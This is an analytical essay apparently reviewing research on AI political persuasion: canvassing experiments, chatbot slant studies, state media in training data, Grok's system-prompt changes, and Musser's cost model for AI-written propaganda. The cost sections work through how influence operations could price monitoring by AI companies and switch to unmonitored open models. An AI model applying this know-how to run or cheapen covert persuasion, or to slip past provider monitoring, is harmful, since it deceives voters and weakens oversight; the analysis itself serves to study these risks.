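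Many of these experiments tested post or adverts, which people can ignore, so Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested doorstep conversations. Voters first filled in an online survey that covered dozens of subjects to hide its connection to the campaign. In the randomised studies, canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so they knew everyone in the political group had received the message. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Incompetent canvassers can't explain this result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

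Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on party labels and have already heard the competing arguments. Campaigns do better when there are no party labels. On ballot measures, where citizens decide a policy directly, campaign contact moved support by an average of 3.2 points. Canvassers in North Carolina also left leaflets about a state Supreme Court race without party labels, and the leaflets raised support for the favoured candidate by about 9 points, give or take 8.

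This research covers two-way conversation, which makes it harder to dismiss than research on adverts. But the canvassers worked from a script, and a model that can answer almost any objection might do better. Kalla and Broockman also measured choices between candidates, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policies. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that campaigns might develop more effective messages.

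Kalla and Broockman also found a possible exception that AI could make more common. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing organisation ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded, then focused on them. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting without such experiments. They warn that these results could be flukes, and the method needed a large, sophisticated organisation. AI canvassers could make such experiments much cheaper.

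There is less evidence on repeated contact, because most of the field experiments estimate what one more contact adds. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that several contacts might have a cumulative effect. In response, Simon and Altay cite a study in which more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters were each shown an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. This is strong evidence against relying on repetition alone. But the effects the study detected were on turnout, and adverts can't adapt to what someone said the week before.

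### Advice that people ask for

A trusted assistant differs from all of these campaigns because the voter starts the conversation. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) cites Pew Research Center survey figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 42% of those users search for information with them. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), Yamil Velez, who co-wrote *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, said AI is becoming less of a "content generator" and more of a personal adviser that people consult about politics. Like the assistant Amodei imagines, such an adviser already has its user's attention.

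Simon and Altay doubt that closeness to an AI would give it much power over people's politics. Romantic partners are about as close as people get, yet research finds little evidence that they change each other's political views. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who share their views. The comparison is useful but limited, because couples who already agree have little to persuade each other of, and few people methodically try to change their partner's vote.

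It also applies more to firm political loyalties than to questions on which people have no view. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Kalla and Broockman's results on ballot measures and the North Carolina court race suggest that such voters are easier to persuade, at least where they have no party labels to go by.

An assistant could influence voters without lying. When Marketplace's reporter asked Anthropic's Claude about a Californian ballot measure on campaign finance, it gave plenty of useful information and summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was about the influence of big money. A voter who knew nothing else about it would have had no reason to question Claude's summary. This slant was probably accidental, but Simon and Altay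 can't rule out that a company would slant its assistant deliberately. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts.

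## The view that power lies with the owners of feeds and chatbots

The third view is that the power to shape opinion lies with the companies that run social media feeds and chatbots, and with any state that can give those companies orders. People open the app or type a question of their own accord, so the companies already have their attention, and the companies' software determines what they see next. Advertisers, campaigns and the operators of fake accounts have to get people's attention before they can persuade anyone.

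Owners pay far less than outsiders to reach each person. If a message changes the mind of one person in 1,000, an outsider who pays 40 cents per exposure spends $400 on each persuaded person, which is too much for most purposes. The owner of a feed can change the rule that ranks posts, and the owner of a chatbot can add a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. Either change reaches every user for almost nothing, and with 100 million users, the same rate of persuasion would change 100,000 minds. The owner may still lose users or attract regulators. So the sceptics' point that attention is scarce applies to a foreign troll farm but hardly at all to the owner of a feed, while their point that minds are hard to change applies to both.

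### Deciding what the models will argue

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded human experts, and they describe two ways this could concentrate influence. First, the richest companies, campaigns and states could get the best systems. Second, even if everybody had the same access, influence could flow to the companies that build the models rather than to the users, because those companies decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

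Two referendum campaigns could rent the same model at the same price, but one would have an advantage if the model produced forceful arguments for its side and hedged arguments for the other. The supplier wouldn't have to refuse either campaign. In the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, so a model that gave one side fewer facts would probably weaken that side's case, and this would be much harder to spot than a refusal.

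A campaign in this position could look for another model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already warned that privileged access to post-training (further training of a finished model, here to make it persuasive) could strengthen powerful actors. LSE reports that they also said people with little computing power could use the same techniques to build persuasive systems without the big developers' safeguards. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. All this weakens a supplier's power over campaigns, but it does much less to weaken the supplier's power over its own users, because a campaign that has trained its own model still has to get people to talk to it.

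### States and the text that models learn from

A government that controls an AI developer can build its own account of events into the models, a risk that Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. It can also influence models it doesn't control, as the CSMaP paper describes, because developers train on the open web, where governments publish a lot of free material.

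The paper's main case is China. The researchers searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the state. Such passages appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

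Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model like this, so the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their judgements were no better than chance. The researchers think that this influence has so far been indirect and unintended, but that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

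Smaller languages may be more exposed to state influence, since they have less other text to dilute state media. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter such text out, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. None of these studies measured whether reading the chatbots' answers changed people's minds.

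Outsiders can also reach an owner's audience through chatbots that search the web. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, an AFP report in Arab News said that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated an unfounded allegation, bearing the hallmarks of a Russian campaign, against a Senate candidate. When AFP tried the tools later, they cited fact-checkers instead.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

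Estimates of how many Americans turn to chatbots for news or political information depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that only 13% get news from chatbots, although far more use them to search for information. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters that caucusai helped design, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, caucusai, 2026). But in a survey cited by AFP shortly before the midterms, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look up election information, a category that included candidates and ballot measures.

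One in five adults in Britain used a chatbot or AI search for information about the 2026 elections, according to the newsletter anchorchange. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across 48 countries and territories, but Press Gazette (2026) notes that it did not rise in Britain or the United States.

Only a minority of people still use chatbots for news, but using them to look things up has become ordinary, and many people look up information about elections. Others will see AI answers at the top of their search results without choosing to.

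Some voters go further and ask whom to vote for. In one case described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a Los Angeles voter wanted to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised backing the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. Claude chose between the two alternatives on the basis of a goal the voter had supplied.

### Whether a built-in slant moves people

Owners might influence opinion without trying to, if their models favour one side and users come to favour it too. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, suggested a large effect. The researchers recruited 935 registered American voters before the 2024 election and had most of them discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three models of the time. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden. After five exchanges, Biden's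 lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The researchers couldn't say which feature of the conversations caused the change.

A later experiment with newer models found no such effect. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured where 43 models stood on particular issues, then picked the most liberal and the most conservative for each. Their 1,523 participants gave opinions on proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, some straight away and others after talking to a model for three minutes. When the model had no instruction to take a side, its slant made a difference of −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A gentle instruction to argue for one side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

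Aldahoul and colleagues ran the better test of slant, because they compared models that leaned in opposite directions on the same issue. They found no significant effect, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.4 percentage points, when converted at the rate their other results imply. So they could easily have missed a one-point effect, which would mean a lot of people in a very large audience.

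*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) did find a small effect from reading alone. Its 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia's words or in summaries by GPT-4o. The standard AI summaries were accurate, but they left readers 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale, or about 2.5 points out of 100. Summaries deliberately given a liberal framing had about twice the effect. The effect of the standard summaries is fragile, because it was undetectable when liberals, moderates and conservatives were considered separately. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell suggests that such effects could compound in people who use chatbots often, but the experiment didn't test this.

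Deliberate slant works more reliably, even when users don't know about it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had people talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot without knowing which (299 Republicans and Democrats, according to GeekWire). The slanted versions influenced their opinions and decisions whatever they had believed before. Slant can also work without falsehoods or open partisanship. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing defence spending in terms of particular values was enough to change how 336 participants set the budget.

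The experiments suggest that people have more to fear from an owner who deliberately biases a chatbot than from the unintended bias of today's models. An owner could do this easily, since the 10.6-point difference came from changing only the system prompt.

### Grok and X

Elon Musk controls both the feed of the social network X, formerly Twitter, and the chatbot Grok, which his company xAI makes. Users tag Grok under a post on X to ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers there. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

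*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt of Grok 4, which encourages Grok to search X widely. If a user demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. These instructions aren't slanted, but whoever can edit the prompt can change how Grok handles politics for everyone. Changes of this kind have already gone wrong. The CSMaP paper notes that xAI acknowledged one change to Grok's software had steered it towards a specific political topic. Shu and colleagues recount that Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X after another change permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

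Grok's ordinary political answers are less one-sided than people might expect from its owner's reputation. On a set of survey questions, Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's models were on average the most conservative, but every model they tested, including Grok, leaned Democratic. They also asked several models 883 real political questions and had other models classify the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast gave conservative answers 13% of the time, more than any other model, but gave liberal ones 20% of the time.

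Musk has blamed AI's left-wing lean on "woke" training data. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and found that most of the lean appeared during that training, which the developer controls. Either Musk has not tried very hard to tilt Grok's everyday answers, or a lasting tilt is harder to produce than a line in a prompt suggests, and the evidence doesn't show which.

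Grok has done respectably as a fact-checker. *Fact-check?* cites a comparison in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which professionals agreed with one another. Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, and the people who asked for them leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If users choose chatbots along political lines, the owner of one with a known slant will mostly reach people who already agree with it.

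Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, may spread a slant to people who don't use Grok, because other chatbots can cite it in their answers. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that the encyclopedia launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Early studies found it further to the right than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of its articles on politicians, found that they were favourable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less favourable to social liberals. Grok was one of the four models used to judge the articles, and it also rated Grokipedia's content as biased.

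### What holds owners back

Users can leave a feed or chatbot they distrust, and a slant they can see reduces their trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The most strongly worded warning cut the persuasive effect by 28%. It also made people argue back more, trust AI less and feel less willing to repeat the exercise. An owner whose slant was exposed would therefore lose some trust and influence, but nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained in this study, even though people read the warning just before the conversation.

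*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports warnings, but someone has to know about the slant before they can warn others. Simon and Altay's view that people would notice most attempts is open to doubt. In the policy experiments, whether listeners felt the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Only 20% of Americans find it easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Few seem to try, at least for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that only 4% of those who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the sources.

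Competition has the same weakness, because customers can't punish a slant they don't notice. It does prevent any one company from deciding what everyone hears, provided rivals don't all lean the same way, but at present they do. In the comparison of real political questions, every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by 6 to 24 percentage points. The judges were language models and often disagreed, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Nobody needs to have planned this shared lean, but it means switching chatbots offers less political variety than the number of companies suggests.

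The fact that owners can shift opinion also doesn't prove that any of them are doing it. The Grok incidents show that a company can change its chatbot's political behaviour overnight, but not that xAI was trying to win people over to a cause. A careful owner would leave fewer traces, so the suspicion of manipulation could be as hard to disprove as the claim that intelligence agencies secretly steer thought. Outsiders can look for evidence in chatbots by putting the same question to rival models, or to the same model before and after an update, and publishing the differences. A feed is harder to check, because each user sees a different one and outsiders don't know what the company left out.

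## What it costs to produce the messages

Anyone who doesn't own a feed or chatbot has to pay both to produce messages and to get people to notice them. AI directly lowers the cost of producing them, which matters most if computing power and writers' wages are what has made mass manipulation too expensive.

### Musser's cost model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propaganda outlet would save by generating short social media posts with a language model instead of paying people to write them. If a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*.

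Covert operations don't publish their accounts, so Musser estimated workers' hourly pay and output from journalists' reports about Russia. Job adverts from 2014 and 2015 for the Internet Research Agency, which ran the 2016 Twitter campaign, imply pay of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 a reporter applied to a newer operation, Cyber Front Z, which offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift, or up to 25 an hour. The older agency's Twitter staff wrote five or six posts an hour. These ranges imply a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 per post, with a mean of 44 cents.

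The only cost of a fully automated post is inference, the computing a trained model uses to produce text. Musser assumed posts of about 40 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge by, and put the inference cost, *IC*, at about 1 cent per post. At that price, a model that cost $600 to set up would pay for itself after about 1,400 posts, as many as one employee of Cyber Front Z would write in seven shifts.

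In 2023 Musser thought most operations would still want a person to check the output. This adds two quantities to the model. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one. The second, *p*, is the share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. The combination of model and reviewer is cheaper than a human writer when:

**(w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p < w/L**

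The reviewer gets through α*L* posts an hour, so reviewing each post costs *w*/(α*L*). Generating it costs another *IC*. Dividing the total by *p* spreads the cost of the rejected posts over the usable ones. A human-written post costs 44 cents on average. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, reviewing a post costs 44 ÷ 5 = 8.8 cents, and inference adds 1 cent, for a total of 9.8 cents. If half the model's posts are usable, each usable post costs 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 cents, less than half the cost of a human-written one.

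Inference is such a small part of the cost that the condition is roughly α > 1/*p*. Musser let α range from 2 to 10 and found that savings begin, on average, once about 25% of a model's posts are usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of a post by up to 70%. If 75% of the output were usable, an operation posting ten million times would save about $3 million, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

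In the data that Twitter released on state-linked campaigns between 2018 and 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded ten million posts, by Musser's estimate. Writing that many by hand would have cost only about $4.4 million. A government could have afforded this even before language models existed, though the labour costs might have stopped a small group.

The model's inputs are rough. They come from a handful of reports about one country, except for the values of α, which come from studies of programmers because no one has made similar measurements of propagandists. The model also assumes that operators want to save money. Musser points out that a department whose status depends on its headcount might not want to, and that Russia was slow to adopt deepfakes after analysts had predicted a wave of them. On the other hand, the model leaves out improvements in quality, such as letting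 people who write the target language badly produce fluent text.

### What monitoring by AI companies adds

A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close propagandists' accounts. Musser treats this as an extra cost to the propagandist. Each generated post has a small probability, λ, of being detected, and each detection costs *P* in lost staff time. Musser assumes half an hour to two hours of work, worth $6.84 on average.

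In the example above, a detection rate of one post in 1,000 would raise the price of a usable post by only 1.4 cents. A rate of one in 100 would raise it by about 14 cents, to 33 cents, which is cheaper than a human writer. Monitoring would make the model uneconomic at a rate of about one in 56. Musser estimates that a model with 75% usable output would become uneconomic at a detection rate of 4% on average.

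These figures assume that the operator's only alternative is to go back to writing by hand. Anyone can download an open model and run it without supervision, and then the comparison changes. Suppose the best open model is 90% as good, so that 45% of its posts are usable instead of 50%. A usable post from it costs 9.8 ÷ 0.45 = 21.8 cents. Monitoring can then add at most 2.2 cents to the price of the commercial model's posts before the operator switches. Over ten million posts that comes to about $220,000, in line with Musser's estimate of under $250,000 for a gap of this size. (Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for models with 75% and 70% usable output, but this looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives about $100,000.)

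In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues likewise expected propagandists to turn to open models if companies restricted the best ones. Monitoring may still be worthwhile, because the cost model counts lost working time but not the damage to an operation if the company exposes it publicly.

### The same sums at 2026 prices

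Musser's most expensive commercial option was GPT-4, which cost $60 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists a 2023 version at that price. Far better models now cost less than 1% of that. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember each cost 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these prices.

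At that rate, generating a 40-token post costs 0.002 cents, compared with 0.24 cents for GPT-4 in 2023. The operator also pays for the instructions, and 500 tokens of instructions would bring the total to 0.007 cents per post, or $700 for ten million posts.

The true figure could be higher, because many models generate reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that too. Willison warns that this has made prices per token a poor guide to cost. But even with 1,000 tokens of reasoning behind every post, ten million posts would cost $5,700. The most capable models are much more expensive, at $8 for input and $40 for output, and the same posts would cost about $56,000 without any reasoning.

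Competition has helped push prices down. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80%, while cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6 Luna is even cheaper.

This steep fall in prices makes little difference to an operation that reviews every post. In the worked example, the reviewer accounts for 17.6 of the 19.6 cents, so free inference would save only 2 cents a post. Doing without the reviewer would save far more. Musser thought this was already workable in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters. Models have become much more reliable since then, so a more ambitious operation might also settle for spot checks. Reviewing one post in every hundred would add about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each post.

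### A conversation with every adult

Conversations take more computing than posts, but automating them also saves more on labour. A 14-minute conversation like those in the policy experiments would cost $1.28 in human time at the midpoint of Musser's wage range. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in inference for each chatbot conversation they obtained through Meta, Facebook's parent company.

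Some newer figures are higher than this and others are lower. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) estimates the cost of running 228 five-turn conversations with each of several models. The tested model cost between $2.67 for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $28.70 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or about 1 to 13 cents per conversation.

The cheapest models of late 2026 cost even less. The model has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, so input adds up faster than output. Suppose it processes 20,000 tokens in total and writes 2,000. At OpenAI's listed prices, GPT-6 Luna would cost 0.2 cents for the input and 0.1 cents for the output, or 0.3 cents in total. The same conversation would cost 24 cents with one of the most expensive models.

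The United States has about 260 million adults. At 5 cents per conversation, one conversation with each of them would cost $13 million, and one a day for a year would cost about $4.7 billion.

These sums can be compared with spending on American elections and covert operations. Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for ’28* reports that political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 election cycle. USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) reports that the top-spending candidate, James Talarico in the Texas Senate race, had spent $136 million by late October. Outlook India's *US Midterms* gives $489 million for the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned group that can raise unlimited donations. For covert operations, Musser cites an estimate of about $10 million for the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget. Musser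 also cites public contracts worth at least $60 million between governments and private influence firms from January 2019 to November 2020.

| Computing cost or budget | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| One conversation with every US adult, at 0.3 cents | $0.8 million |
| Internet Research Agency, 2014 | about $10 million |
| One conversation with every US adult, at 5 cents | $13 million |
| Known state contracts with influence firms, 2019–20 | at least $60 million |
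| Talarico's Senate campaign | $136 million |
| One conversation a day for a year, at 0.3 cents | $285 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $489 million |
| One conversation a day for a year, at 5 cents | $4.7 billion |
| All US political advertising, 2025–26 | $12.1 billion |

At the 5-cent price, a single Senate candidate could have paid for ten conversations with every adult in the country. Daily conversations for a year would cost almost two-fifths of what all American political advertisers spent over the two-year cycle, so no single campaign could afford them at that price. With the cheapest models, the Senate Leadership Fund could afford them, and so could some individuals, such as Elon Musk, who gave Republican candidates and groups about $445 million, according to Outlook India.

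A state that didn't want to depend on an American company would have to run an open model itself. Musser estimated that a large operation could keep its computing costs within ten times what the big companies charge. At ten times the price, the 0.3-cent conversation would cost 3 cents, and one conversation with each American adult would cost about $8 million in total.

Daily conversations with a top model, however, would cost about $23 billion a year at 24 cents each, nearly twice the total for political advertising. Campaigns and most other outsiders could not afford that much computing.

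The companies that run popular chatbots already pay costs on this scale. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one 5-cent conversation a day, the computing would cost about $2.2 billion a year. The companies pay for the computing whether or not they slant the answers, because they expect to make money from the service.

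### Training a persuasive model

Musser compared two ways an operation might get a model trained for its own purposes. The cheaper way is to take an existing open model and train it further. Researchers had done this for about $600 and reached the general standard of GPT-3.5. The more expensive way is to train a new model from scratch, which Musser priced at $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 had cost.

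If every post from the new model were usable, compared with 85% from the adapted one, it would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. One study estimates that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, so even China would need most of a year to recover the money. A better open model might be released before then. The Chinese comments also come from many separate officials, none of whom would gain much by paying for the training.

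If the new custom model needed no human help, it would pay off after 10.7 million posts compared with writing them by hand. But if the open models could also work unaided, the custom model would save hardly any more labour than they would.

These calculations cover the cost of usable text. Making a model more persuasive also requires data on which messages change minds, and this data is probably the largest expense. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after each one, to train a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. They then used it to choose among candidate replies written by another model. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

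Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with a paid survey participant cost a total of about $2.39. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost around $135,000. Training a model on them would cost much less. OpenAI lists a price of $25 per million tokens for further training of GPT-4o, the model Hackenburg and colleagues adapted as their judge. If each conversation came to 3,000 tokens, one pass through the data would cost about $4,200. OpenAI is closing this service and no longer accepts new users, so the price is only a rough guide. Salaries and failed attempts would add to the total, but a well-funded campaign could afford it.

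The method costs much more than an ordinary chatbot because the judge has to score every candidate reply. Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 candidates at each turn, and 20 in their last study. For the 20,000-token conversation above, scoring would cost between 90 cents and $1.50 at OpenAI's list price for an adapted GPT-4o, before any discount for repeated text. One such conversation with every American adult would cost $230 million to $390 million, compared with $13 million for an ordinary chatbot. A judge at the lowest 2026 prices would cut the scoring cost to about 4 cents per conversation, but somebody would first have to show that it chose replies equally well.

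Training on public data may be a cheaper way to make a model persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small open model on a published collection of arguments whose effects other researchers had already measured. In a test with 835 people, its texts changed attitudes more than texts from the same model without this training. A further, more elaborate round of training had no detectable benefit. The evidence is mixed, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the method with a judge reliably made models more persuasive, but training them to imitate successful conversations did not.

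### What data on individuals would add

A campaign could also pay to learn about each person so that the model can tailor its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of tailoring, using people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. On average, tailoring added 0.43 scale points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than 1 point.

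The average effect in their experiments was 9.4 points, so tailoring made a conversation about 5% more persuasive. If the conversation costs $2.39, a campaign should be willing to pay about 11 cents for data on each person. At that price, data on every adult in the country would cost roughly $29 million, which many campaigns couldn't justify for so small a gain. They might not need to buy much anyway, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Data may be more valuable for deciding whom to approach, which affects the cost of getting people to listen.

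An assistant that had known someone for years, like the one Amodei describes, would need much more data. Suppose it kept 100,000 tokens of notes on each user, about the length of a novel, and processed them before each of seven replies. This would add 7 cents to a conversation at the lowest prices, or 0.7 cents with the discount that OpenAI gives for text its model has recently processed. If every American adult had one conversation a day, the notes alone would cost between $660 million and $6.6 billion a year. That is expensive for an outsider, but a company whose customers want an assistant that remembers them can charge them for it.

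### Whether production is the limit

Production costs limit only the most expensive plans, such as giving every citizen a daily conversation with the best available model. Governments could already afford posts when people wrote them, and a Senate campaign can now afford a single AI conversation with everyone in a large country. Small groups gain the most from the fall in prices, because they could never have paid hundreds of writers.

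Musser's model covers only the writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' three recruitment trials, a conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68 in total, and almost all of that went on finding people and persuading them to take part. The computing cost about 5 cents per conversation. If it had been free, the cost per person persuaded would have been about 2% lower.

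## What it costs to get people to listen

The best evidence on what it costs to get people to talk to a persuasive chatbot comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments and then tried to buy conversations with the public. The experiments involved 10,417 people, and the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the work, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

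### Chatbots against campaign videos

The first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,150 participants. About half of them talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that immigrants without legal status should get in-state college tuition. A quarter watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The rest watched an unrelated video. The typical participant in the chatbot group wrote about 100 words, and the chatbot wrote about 260.

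The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. (These are the rounded figures in the paper's text. Its appendix gives about 15.5 and 7 points for the tuition question alone, which would reduce every cost given below by more than a quarter without changing the ranking.) Half of the chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI, with no detectable difference in how many people they persuaded.

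The second experiment, with a newer Claude model and 5,267 new participants, used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds because few campaigns can get voters to watch a three-minute video. The chatbot did better than the advert when arguing against a higher minimum wage (12.5 points to 9.7) and worse when arguing for transgender people's access to restrooms (6.0 to 9.8). On tuition they were close, at 20.3 and 19.1. Across all three issues, the shares of people won over differed by a tenth of a point, though the adverts did slightly better on the finer five-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has since found that newer models beat campaign adverts.

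### The price of a conversation

In February 2025, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to chat with an AI. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 in advertising and 5 cents in computing, or $3.68 in total. The researchers assumed that 5% of these people would stay persuaded, as in the first experiment, so each persuaded person cost about $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05).

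A month later they tried again and offered a $1 gift card. They spent $96.35 on adverts and $168 on gift cards. Of the people who opened the chat, 59% typed nothing and 102 typed at least one message. This brought the cost down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded person. But one message is a low bar for a conversation, and only 73 people replied at least twice. Counting only those 73, the cost rises to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded person, so the gift card saved almost nothing.

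The third method was to recruit people on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. With fees and computing, a conversation there cost about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded person. This is the most trustworthy of the chatbot figures because the researchers had measured the 5-point effect in experiments on Prolific, with the same kind of people. For the Meta figures, they had to assume the effect would be just as large among people who clicked on an advert, even though, judging by the transcripts, Prolific's participants were more willing to engage. The Meta trials also included only 55 conversations, so allowing for chance alone, the true price of each could easily be anywhere from about $2.80 to $4.90.

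### Where the $100 for video comes from

Chen and colleagues estimated that video adverts cost $100 per persuaded person, which makes chatbots look like better value. Campaign practitioners had told them that YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. The researchers then assumed that a real campaign would achieve only 1% of the experiment's long-term effect of 5 percentage points. That is 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000, and 2,000 views cost $100.

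The 1% was the lowest answer in their survey of experts. At the median answer, 14%, a campaign would persuade one person for every 143 views, for about $7. At the highest answer, 60%, the cost would be less than $2 per person.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Share of experimental effect assumed to carry over | Cost per persuaded person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
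| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participant | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Video advert, lowest expert answer | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video advert, median expert answer | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Video advert, highest expert answer | $0.05 | 60% | $1.67 |

The ranking depends almost entirely on this assumption. Video becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once slightly more than 2% of its effect carries over, even though the calculation doesn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. At the median answer, a chatbot conversation would have to cost about 36 cents to compete with video, roughly a tenth of its price on Meta. The practitioners' price for video was also on the high side, since the normal range is $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, according to data from Google.

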